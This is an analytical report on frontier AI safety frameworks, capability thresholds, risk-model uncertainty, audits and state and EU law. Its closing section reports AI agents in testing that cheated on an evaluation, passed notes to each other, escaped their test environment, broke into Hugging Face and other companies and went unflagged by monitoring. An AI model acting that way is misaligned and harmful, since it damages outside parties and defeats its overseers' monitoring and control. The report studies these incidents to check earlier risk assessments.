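Anthropic's first level and OpenAI's High level in biology describe roughly the same danger, a beginner with a known weapon. The companies differ much more in cybersecurity, where OpenAI defines a Critical level and Anthropic has no threshold. Anthropic said in its 2025 policy that the right level was not yet clear, and it dropped the category in February 2026. It still tests its systems for hacking skill and restricts what the public ones will do.

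The thresholds also depend on words that careful people could interpret differently, such as "significant" help, "many" systems and a "hardened" target. Anthropic defines some of its terms in footnotes. For example, a well-funded team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates, and the rare specialists number in the hundreds worldwide. These definitions narrow the disagreement but don't specify which score on which test would meet the threshold.

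### Abilities are not risks

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". These are risk thresholds, because they set the likelihood and severity of harm a company will accept. The companies have mostly published capability thresholds instead.

Capability thresholds could be tied to an explicit limit on risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a model policy in which a company first states how much risk it will tolerate. The company then chooses a measurable sign of danger and a measurable sign that the safeguards work, and uses a risk model to show that the safeguards keep the remaining risk below its limit. Without a stated limit, nobody can tell whether a threshold is too high, because the company hasn't said what level of harm it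 is meant to prevent.

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to work backwards from the companies' thresholds to the expected harm they imply. For cyberattacks, they used the same kind of calculation as SaferAI and added a factor for how the company releases the system. The factor is 1 for access through a public service and lower if access is restricted to vetted users. It can be higher if anyone can download the system, since users can then remove the safeguards.

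They calculated that, for a system like Claude Mythos Preview, keeping the extra harm below a billion dollars a year would require cutting exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would give, which implies that public access would add about 67 billion dollars of harm a year. They started from the estimate of 500 billion dollars of existing cybercrime. At the bottom of that estimate's range, 100 billion, public access would add about 13 billion, and the company would have to cut exposure to about 7.5% to stay below the same limit.

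The conclusion that unrestricted public access would exceed a billion dollars therefore holds at either end of the range. But it depends on the researchers' other figures, including the number of extra attacks and the effect of each kind of release, which they describe as their own illustrative assumptions. They also acknowledge that they compare a yearly total with California's limit for a single incident. The calculation is useful for seeing what a company would have to prove about its access controls, but it can't show that any existing controls are good enough.

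One proposed minimum trigger doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a system could completely take over The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, with a fixed computing budget. No system released before 2026 had done so. To keep one lucky run from triggering the rule, it applies only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. But with the proposed method, a single success in ten runs gives a lower end of about 0.25%, which would still trigger the rule. The rule is also likely to miss some capable systems, since one with a true success rate of 5% would fail all ten runs about 60% of the time.

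The same method produced no number for biological weapons. An analyst would need to know how many people would attempt an attack, how much AI would improve their chances at each stage, and how many people a successful attack would kill, and there is little evidence on any of the three.

### Two ratings at OpenAI

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI reported that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a beginner cause severe biological harm. It gave the rating because it couldn't rule this out, and added the safeguards as a precaution. The laboratory trial with beginners that summer didn't settle the matter either.

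The next rating relied on more direct evidence. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI ran further tests and announced on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that Astra was its first system to reach the threshold. The company judged that Astra, with the right tools, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

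A system is Critical if it meets either half of the definition, and this judgement corresponds to the first half, finding and exploiting unknown flaws. Evidence on the second half, carrying out a whole attack on a hardened target, is more mixed. Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network but did not succeed against Irregular's fully hardened targets. The label "Critical" alone therefore doesn't show which of these abilities a system has.

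OpenAI was also rewriting the policy while applying it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the rewrite on 18 August, two weeks before the rating, and estimated that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI still used the April 2025 wording for its ratings in October.

Under that wording, OpenAI should halt further development of a Critical system until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Eight weeks after the Astra rating, it released another system that met the threshold, GPT-6.1 Terra, to ChatGPT subscribers and outside developers, giving invoice processing as an example use. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), Terra has the protections built for Astra and costs developers a dollar per million input tokens (the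 chunks of text a system reads).

Two systems can therefore share OpenAI's highest cyber rating and pose very different risks. Only a small group got access to Astra's full cyber abilities, while Terra is cheap and widely available. How dangerous that is depends on whether the safeguards work, which the rating does not measure.

### Anthropic and the rare specialist

Anthropic has repeatedly judged that its systems have reached CB-1 but not CB-2. On 1 September, it published a *System Card* (2026) that held this view "with some uncertainty" for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same underlying system with stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic had reworded CB-2 earlier in the year, according to the contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026) for August, so judgements from different months may not refer to the same threshold.

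It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz quotes the main evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams of experts used the system for 16 hours on a research scenario involving either bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, or rare-earth elements. Graders scored the teams' reports.

Some results suggested that the system had reached the threshold. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of the 16 people said they could not have finished in the time allowed without the system, as did 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the system overestimated how new its ideas were and cited literature of little relevance.

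CB-2 is about replacing a rare specialist, so feasibility and judgement probably matter more than speed. An assistant that does three weeks of reading in two days may still propose experiments that an expert would reject. The figure of 15 days is also the graders' estimate, and people who have just used a tool may overrate how much they needed it.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but asks what higher score would have changed it. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a system has crossed a threshold. This leaves the company free to interpret each modest improvement as too small to matter. If feasibility rose by one point with each new system, nobody outside Anthropic would know in advance whether the limit was 5 out of 10 or 8.

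### A threshold reached by forecast

Anthropic's threshold for AI research does contain a number. Anthropic counts the threshold as reached if AI could double the pace of progress, or if its systems could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A company that automated this work could improve its systems so fast that every other danger would arrive sooner.

Doubling the pace means making two years of normal progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a developer triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its methods, a ninefold improvement. At double the pace, it would achieve two years' worth, an 81-fold improvement, in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the pace, because computing power and other things also limit progress.

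In its August 2026 report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated that Anthropic's figures implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the systems Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those systems had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the systems had not.

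On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had reached the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future systems and on its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this filing with two earlier versions. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a major acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it might "imminently" reach the threshold.

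The day before, Anthropic had published its judgement that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since one is about a single system and the other is about where the research is heading. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic couldn't be confident about Mythos 5.2, because METR had estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 times, and potentially up to three times, inside the company. That estimate was for a newer internal system, though he considers the two systems close in ability.

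Acting on a forecast makes sense here because measurements of the pace of progress arrive late. By the time a trend is visible in test scores, the company has already done the research behind it. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. According to Zinner, Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing the forecasts, and the filing doesn't specify the future systems or how much acceleration the company expects from them.

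Reaching the threshold commits Anthropic to projects including keeping central logs of all important AI development, searching them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and improving its security and alignment tests. Later that month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a 14-day wait before new systems can help to build their successors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

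Anthropic finished one of the planned projects before it declared the threshold met. It had promised to find ways around its own biological safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to report them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. Its staff compared an automated system with rewards programmes run between April and September. The goal had a deadline and a comparison group, which makes it easier to check than most safety promises, although Anthropic did the comparison itself.

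### How outsiders grade the policies

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, scored twelve company policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. The scores vary by subject in an informative way:

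| Subject | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying each other, because other industries have long had risk officers and internal audits. Seven of the twelve policies scored zero on internal audit. Risk analysis would still score lowest if companies copied each other's best practices, which suggests that missing methods are part of the problem and that better intentions alone would not fix it. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for unknown dangers.

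These grades measure companies' written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The researchers checked whether a commitment existed, not how good it was. They also used a standard that SaferAI had helped to develop, and a different grader might weight the criteria differently. Anthropic's first place may be out of date because the company rewrote its policy in February 2026, after the grades were given.

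Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, examined Anthropic's original 2023 policy as if it were a scientific instrument. She identified six problems:

1. Several systems could cause a catastrophe together even if each is below the threshold.
2. The policy covered only harm "directly caused" by AI, which left out indirect effects such as an arms race.
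3. Its highest safety levels had no definition.
4. It defined catastrophe with figures, such as thousands of deaths, but did not justify them.
5. Attempts by testers to provoke dangerous behaviour can't cover every possible use.
6. Nobody held the developer responsible for wrongly rating a dangerous system as safe.

Anthropic has since changed its policy on several of these points, but not always in the way she wanted. It no longer builds the policy around numbered safety levels. It also removed the figures from its definition of catastrophe, which now refers to threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. That avoids an arbitrary number but makes the definition harder to apply. Outside reviewers now read some of its risk reports, which partly addresses the sixth problem. The first problem remains, since testing one system at a time can miss what a user could do with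 two.

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes a harsher criticism of five policies published up to early 2025. It appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI, but the views are the writers' own. They accuse the companies of treating a test result as the upper limit of what a system can do, when it shows only the minimum. To make the point, they reprinted sentences from the policies and inserted the missing qualifications, such as "we believe" or "we assess".

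They also want a company to estimate the chance that it failed to foresee a dangerous ability, that it failed to detect one, and that it can't protect against one, as well as the risk that remains after all safeguards. None of the five policies provided for such estimates. Anthropic's policy at the time excluded highly persuasive AI because the danger was poorly understood, but Collman and colleagues argue that poor understanding is a reason to assume the risk is higher.

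The companies' language has improved since then, and Anthropic's "with some uncertainty" is the kind of qualification that was missing. The demand for numbers is harder to meet. Researchers can partly estimate the chance of failing to detect an ability by training a system to hide one and checking whether testers find it. The chance of an unforeseen danger is the kind of figure that Narayanan and Kapoor consider too unreliable to guide policy. Collman and colleagues think a guess is better than none, because a company that omits the number in effect assumes the risk is small enough to ignore.

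### Why companies want to keep rewriting the rules

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. One reason it gives for revising this "living document" is that nobody knows which tests will matter for systems that don't exist yet. The original policy required tests after every fourfold increase in computing power, a rule tied to how developers improved their systems in 2023.

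The second reason is competition. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own systems to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The company now argues that pausing while less careful competitors continued could make the world less safe. It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and has promised to follow the recommendations when it can be confident that its competitors are doing so too.

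GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that some of these recommendations used to be commitments. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse regardless of what its competitors do. But at certain thresholds, it only recommends that developers make a strong argument that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely.

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and argued for the new version. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that he wants people to treat them as "works in progress rather than sacred cows". A critical reply, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, objects that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and asks whether the company had benefited from people believing its promises.

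Karnofsky is right that a fixed list of tests would soon be useless, but replacing an outdated test is different from removing the consequence of failing it. By March 2025, Collman and colleagues had already noticed one such removal, the disappearance of Anthropic's promise to plan its finances for a possible pause. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies' commitments had weakened without a clear explanation. If companies published a reason for each change, readers could at least tell whether it replaced an outdated test or removed a consequence.

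On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed addressing the competition problem with limits that every developer would share, based partly on perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a system predicts text (lower is better). The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives his figures on a logarithmic scale. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. He expects more to appear at around 0.68 to 0.7. Developers would agree not to pass a limit until they had better ways to monitor AI systems.

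One advantage of perplexity over capability tests is that developers can measure it before anyone has thought of a particular danger. But it is an even less direct measure of risk. Pachocki acknowledges that developers use different test texts, that the score doesn't correspond to particular tasks, and that letting a system reason step by step makes it more capable without changing the score. OpenAI measured its figures on private code, so outsiders can't verify them.

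By 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards each time a system is about to pass a shared limit. They left open who would enforce this, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a policy explaining how they set thresholds, assess whether a system could pose a catastrophic risk, and apply safeguards, including for systems that only their own staff use. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. A developer that breaks its policy can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear.

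New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines catastrophic risk similarly, with the same figures. It also requires developers to publish their safety procedures and to report incidents within 72 hours.

Neither state sets a maximum level of risk or a shared capability threshold. Because California fines developers for breaking their own promises, a cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise less. Anthropic says it handles legal definitions of catastrophic risk in documents separate from its main policy. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, complained that Anthropic's separate compliance policy has no binding provisions on internal use. Readers may therefore have to look beyond a developer's main policy to learn what the developer is legally bound to do.

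The European Union sets out the method in more detail. Under its AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose systems must assess and reduce large-scale risks, and can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a safety policy. They must identify risks, test their systems, model how harm could occur, define risk levels in advance, and decide whether the risk is acceptable before going ahead.

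The Code requires "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't specify which methods qualify. An aviation engineer could meet such a requirement with a fault tree and decades of failure records. For AI, one of the most developed public examples is SaferAI's cyberattack model, which its creators don't consider ready for decisions that depend on exact figures. If a developer submitted a similar model, officials would have to decide whether the best available method was good enough.

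## Whether a framework can make up for missing measurements

An official who receives a risk model built mostly on expert guesses has to judge how much the structure adds to those guesses. When analysts multiply many small estimates together, some of the errors cancel out, but the result is still less certain than any single estimate.

### How errors grow

Suppose an analyst estimates the yearly damage from one kind of attack by multiplying five quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of getting into a network, the chance of doing damage once inside, and the cost of each success. Each figure could be ten times too high or ten times too low. On a logarithmic scale, where one step is a factor of ten, each figure could be off by one step in either direction. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and some too low, and the combined error is the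 square root of the sum of the squares:

√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = √5 ≈ 2.24 steps, and 10^2.24 ≈ 170

The analyst therefore knows the product only to within a factor of about 170 either way. If the central estimate is $100 million a year, the true figure could be as low as $600,000 or as high as $17 billion. If all five errors are in the same direction, the factor is 100,000. Running more simulations would give a smoother estimate of this range but would not narrow it.

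SaferAI's ransomware model is more precise than this example on some inputs. Its range for attempts per gang is only about a factor of two and a half either way, but its range for the number of gangs, from 1 to 40, is much closer to the example's. Murray and colleagues found that the spread of possible damage grew with AI capability in almost all of their nine models, and that the human experts gave more weight to extreme outcomes when they considered systems not yet built. The estimates are therefore weakest for the systems that decision-makers worry about most.

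Measuring one of the five quantities exactly would only reduce the combined factor from 170 to 100. Measuring all five to within a factor of two would reduce it to about 5.

### What structure can still do

Uncertainties are rarely equal, and a model can show which one matters most. Suppose an analyst knows four of the five quantities to within a factor of two, but the fifth, the number of attackers, only to within a factor of 100. The estimate is then uncertain by a factor of about 120. Knowing the first four exactly would reduce that only to 100, whereas knowing the number of attackers to within a factor of two would reduce it to about 5, so the analyst should spend any research budget entirely on estimating the number of attackers.

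SaferAI's models did not produce such a clear target, because all four kinds of parameter contributed about equally to the uncertainty. But the human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities. That may mean counting criminals deserves more effort than refining success rates. As Murray and colleagues point out, the difference may also be a result of arithmetic, since a probability of 60% can rise by at most two-thirds, while the number of gangs has no upper limit.

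Writing out the parts also exposes assumptions that a single overall guess would hide. In the ransomware exercise, one expert's figure with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The simulated experts sometimes gave lower estimates of the help from an AI system that could solve a harder task, although they were told that it could solve all the easier ones too.

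A more important assumption sits underneath all nine models, which treat the benchmark scores as accurate. If the testers failed to draw out an AI system's best performance, every scenario is too low at once. Murray and colleagues expect that if analysts wrote the probability of this failure into the models, it would outweigh every other parameter, though they have not measured it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the testers missed something and that the damage would then be ten times higher. An estimate of $100 million a year becomes

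0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 280 million dollars

Adding more scenarios would not reduce this error, because they would all share it.

A rough model is most useful for ranking safeguards. Suppose identity checks would keep out 80% of the attackers, and a better filter would cut each attacker's chance of success by 30%. The checks would leave 20% of the damage and the filter would leave 70%, whether the total is $600,000 or $17 billion. The analyst needs to be roughly right about the two percentages but can be very wrong about the total. However, the ranking isn't enough to decide whether either safeguard is worth its price. Checks that cost $10 million a year would cost far more than the damage they prevent at the bottom of that range, and far less at the top.

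The ranking is also less reliable when the safeguards protect against different attacks. If one stops 80% of invoice fraud and the other stops 80% of ransomware, the better choice depends on which crime does more damage. Suppose the analyst calculates the total damage from each crime using five quantities, each known to within a factor of ten. If the two calculations share no inputs, the ratio between the totals is uncertain by a factor of about 1,450 either way, which is more than the uncertainty in either total alone. Shared inputs cancel out, so if the calculations have three of the five in common, the factor falls to 100.

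### Whether splitting a question improves the answer

All of this assumes that people estimate the parts better than the whole. If an expert could guess the total damage directly to within a factor of 50, splitting it into five guesses that are each accurate to within a factor of ten would make the estimate less accurate.

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) tested this on 280 people who had answered advertisements in a university newspaper. They asked some participants to guess a quantity directly and others to estimate its components, which the researchers then multiplied. The table shows the typical error for each of the ten quantities. An error of 2 means the estimate was twice or half the true value.

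| Quantity | True value | Error, direct guess | Error, split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 3.71 inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US | 3.5 million square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
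| Athletic shoes made in a year | 23.4 million pairs | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Men's trousers made in a year | 124 million pairs | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| World wheat harvest | 4.2 billion bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting estimates into parts improved them for five of the six very large numbers, although the gains for shoes and trousers were small enough to be chance. It worsened the estimates for three of the four ordinary numbers. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large numbers as roughly 20-fold, but they subtracted one median error from the other. The median error fell from about 27 to about 8, which is closer to a threefold improvement.

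They expected splitting to work when the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts aren't all in the same direction. If two figures are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* also warns that multiplied estimates are especially sensitive to correlated errors. The question about Argentine immigrants didn't meet the second condition, because people disagreed about each part as much as about the total.

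By these conditions, parts of the ransomware model are good candidates for splitting. Hardly anyone could guess the total damage from one kind of gang, but victims and insurers know what recovery costs. The number of gangs is a poor candidate because gangs are hard to count. The experiment is an imperfect guide to catastrophes because its extreme quantities were all large numbers that someone could look up, while the probabilities in a catastrophe model are very small and have no published answer.

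Later evidence is limited. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a forum post, quotes a 2006 review of forecasting research that found few studies comparing split forecasts with a control group. According to the review, splitting can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole or when the extra questions tire people out. SaferAI's experts each gave 50 estimates, in two rounds, for a single scenario. The researchers limited the number by skipping steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time.

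The post also cites several writers who argue that multiplying a chain of probabilities reliably underestimates the answer. That happens when people treat linked steps as independent, as in the example of the skilled and unskilled attackers. The post suggests that four forecasters could run a small test of the method with 70 forecasts in less than six hours.

Two other studies come closer to security work. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024), participants gave a direct forecast, worked through the question in parts, and could then revise their forecast. Most participants (69%) changed nothing. The forecasts that did change improved by an average of 0.05 on the Brier score, about the difference between always answering 50% and having modest knowledge of the subject. The people who revised may have been those who had noticed a mistake, so the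 exercise might not help everyone as much.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* tested the analysis of competing hypotheses, a structured technique in which analysts score each piece of evidence against several explanations. The technique did not make the analysts more accurate, but adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then combining the analysts' answers cut the average error by 61%. Risk modellers could easily apply both corrections, but this would not supply knowledge that none of the experts has.

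### What a handful of scenarios leaves out

Even a model with perfect numbers covers only the scenarios someone chose. SaferAI's examples of attackers, targets and methods gave 560 combinations, and the researchers modelled nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues wanted to estimate total risk, but found that experts could give credible estimates only for detailed scenarios, so they gave up some breadth for depth.

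A model that covers only some scenarios gives a lower bound on the total damage, because no scenario can do negative damage. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds. Such a model can show that a risk is over a limit, but not that it is under one. Suppose a government sets a limit of $1 billion a year. If the scenarios in the model total $2 billion, the government can conclude that the risk is over the limit, whatever the model left out. If they total $200 million, it can't conclude that the risk is under the limit, because the missing scenarios might add any amount.

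The lower bound holds only if the estimates inside the model aren't too high. SaferAI's models assume that defenders don't adapt and that attackers always get past an AI system's safeguards, both of which raise the estimated damage. A $2 billion figure calculated this way could be above or below the true total.

Leaving some scenarios out of a risk model does less harm to a ranking of safeguards, except when some safeguards work against many more kinds of attack than others. Protecting an AI system from theft, for example, helps against many kinds of attack but gets credit only for the scenarios in the model, while a filter designed for one of those scenarios gets full credit. The ranking will then favour the filter, so the analyst should at least ask which safeguards would also help in scenarios the model leaves out.

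Nobody has an objective test for when a list of scenarios is long enough. Coverage is incomplete even in cybersecurity, which has standard catalogues of attackers' methods. It is much worse for loss of control, where there are no past cases. Adding detail to each scenario doesn't help. Participants in the workshop behind the paper by Jackson and colleagues doubted that the available data could justify very detailed models, which may look accurate while depending on guesses.

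### Checking a model before the disaster

An insurer can validate a flood model against records of floods, but analysts need other ways to check a model of AI catastrophes, because the model is supposed to help prevent the events that would test it.

Back-testing runs the model on a past period and compares the result with the record. In a rough test of this kind, SaferAI's ransom figures came out fairly close to a count of actual payments. Publishing the prediction in advance is a stricter test. For example, one of Murray and colleagues' ransomware models predicts a substantial rise in attacks per gang once AI systems can solve every task in the BountyBench set of real software flaws. They expect the rise to be large enough for security firms to see. They would want a model reviewed if it predicted ten times more damage and the yearly figures didn't change.

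The record is hard to interpret, however. AI systems keep improving while the crime figures change, so an analyst can't easily attribute a rise to one level of ability. Public catalogues of software flaws don't usually note whether AI helped to exploit them, and sources disagree widely about damage. Criminals also change their methods for reasons unrelated to AI. The Cl0p gang, known for both encrypting and stealing its victims' files, now increasingly only steals them. A model of the older kind of attack could therefore overestimate the number of cases even if its assumptions about AI were right.

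Sensitivity analysis needs no outside data, because the analyst only changes one input at a time and sees how the result changes. In the ransomware baseline of about $102 million a year, raising the number of gangs from the bottom to the top of its range raises the damage from about $10 million to about $410 million. Doubling the average ransom adds only about 20%, because ransoms are a fifth of the damage. An error in the average ransom therefore matters much less than an error in the number of gangs.

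A related check asks whether the model gives the same explanation when different people supply the numbers. SaferAI used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. When the quantities multiply, each one's share depends on the logarithm of its increase. If AI triples the number of gangs and doubles their success rate, the damage rises sixfold, and the shares are

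log 3 ÷ log 6 ≈ 61% for the gangs, and log 2 ÷ log 6 ≈ 39% for the success rate

Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the order of importance stays stable when the estimates come from a different source. The SaferAI results do not yet look stable. Getting into the network was among the most important steps in many scenarios, but in others AI appeared to make it harder. Murray and colleagues suspect that this partly reflects how their simulated experts narrowed the ranges. Even a stable order would show only that the model is internally consistent, because the order could stay the same while the model omits a route.

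Trials can test individual parts of a model. The laboratory trial with beginners did this for biology, although it wasn't designed to. A model that used the forecasts made before the trial would have overstated success on the main tasks by a factor of about two without AI and five with it. Murray and colleagues plan to register predictions before uplift studies in cybersecurity begin, and think this may be the least noisy test available to them. The results would not show whether the analysts had combined the parts correctly.

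Analysts can also build several models and compare them. Weather forecasters do this routinely, and give more weight to models that have predicted well. AI risk models have no such record, so any weights would be guesses. Jackson and colleagues think agreement on how to rank safeguards may matter more than agreement on the size of the damage. If one model estimates $50 million and another $5 billion, but both rank identity checks above filters, a company has a reason to start with identity checks. Agreement is much weaker evidence if the models share benchmarks, experts or authors. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

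### What an independent audit can establish

Outsiders can check whether a company did what it said it did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits in which independent experts verify a developer's safety claims using confidential information, including internal records and staff interviews. It describes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, they could rule out any deception that would materially change their conclusions.

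The paper describes the first level as the peak of current practice and recommends the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons, so an outsider has to take some of the company's information on trust. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that already assess AI companies. They stand to benefit from the growth of auditing, but they are also well placed to know what current assessments can't do.

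An audit can establish that the testers ran as many attempts as they reported, that the safeguards were switched on, and that nobody left out an unfavourable result. But it can't confirm a probability when there are no outcomes to compare it with. Its findings can also become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. They would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties, and would look for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

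### What 22 experts could not settle

The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, published in September 2026, is the fullest account of what remains unsolved. Jackson and colleagues drew on a meeting of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and AI governance, and on their own further analysis. They set out to organise the open questions without trying to answer them, and they separate problems that come from missing data, from disagreements about concepts, and from institutions that don't exist or don't cooperate. A better framework could help with the disagreements about concepts, but it would not supply the missing data.

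One unsettled concept is the basic design of the models. Analysts can model a scenario as a fault tree, an event tree, a Bayesian network or in several other ways, and they don't agree on which suits which kind of AI risk. Two teams that model the same attack in different forms may struggle to compare their results. Cybersecurity has a shared catalogue of attackers' steps, MITRE ATT&CK, but there is no equivalent for weapons of mass destruction, manipulation or loss of control, so each team has to create its own list.

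Most models also describe a single point in time and ignore how attackers and defenders react to each other. Instead of modeling these reactions, analysts could rebuild the models often, but participants worried that the field doesn't have enough people or money to do that. They did not agree on how often to update a model, but generally thought that events such as the release of a much stronger AI system or the failure of an important assumption should prompt an update. The paper suggests keeping a register of every assumption, with its evidence and a level of confidence, so that analysts can see which ones new information has undermined. This is cheap compared with most of the other proposals.

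The institutional questions may be the hardest. Some participants wanted developers to produce at least the baseline models, which outsiders could then challenge using their own information. Others pointed to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines many independently built models into one assessment. The paper warns that the panel has been open to political pressure from governments that prefer low estimates, and AI companies would have similar reasons to prefer them. Companies may also hesitate to report a dangerous scenario before they have a remedy, for fear of lawsuits. Participants suggested legal protection for good-faith disclosures and a neutral body to collect reports, as NASA does for aviation safety.

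The paper compares only two proposed methods in detail, SaferAI's and a Bayesian network for setting thresholds, and people who developed each of them helped write it. Ziosi and colleagues warn that when any such list shows few open problems for a topic, researchers may just not understand the topic well enough to say what is wrong.

### The summer of 2026 as a check

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI systems and data for other developers. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that the agents were trying to cheat on an internal evaluation, had passed notes to one another for months beforehand, and had also breached a second company. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude systems had hacked three companies during tests. In September, OpenAI reported another escape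 and paused training.

These were not catastrophes, but they are the closest thing so far to outcomes against which anyone can check earlier assessments.

| Earlier assessment | What it held | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues, December 2025 | Nine scenarios, all with human attackers | AI agents under test carried out the attacks |
| Brundage and colleagues, January 2026 | Harm can arise from systems that a company never releases | The breaches came from tests inside the companies |
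| AISI, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access | AI agents broke into real companies |
| METR, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on tests more than any other public system METR had tested with the same software | OpenAI agents attacked a real company to cheat on a test |
| METR, June 2026 | OpenAI had caught its system's misbehaviour, which suggested it would catch something worse | OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing |

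The assessments of hazards hold up fairly well. AISI had good reason to stress that its simulated networks were easier than real ones, but AI agents from leading developers were breaking into real companies within months. METR had also measured cheating, the tendency that seems to have driven the July attack, but recorded it as a problem for its own scores. No published estimate connected cheating to the chance that an agent would leave the test and damage somebody else's systems.

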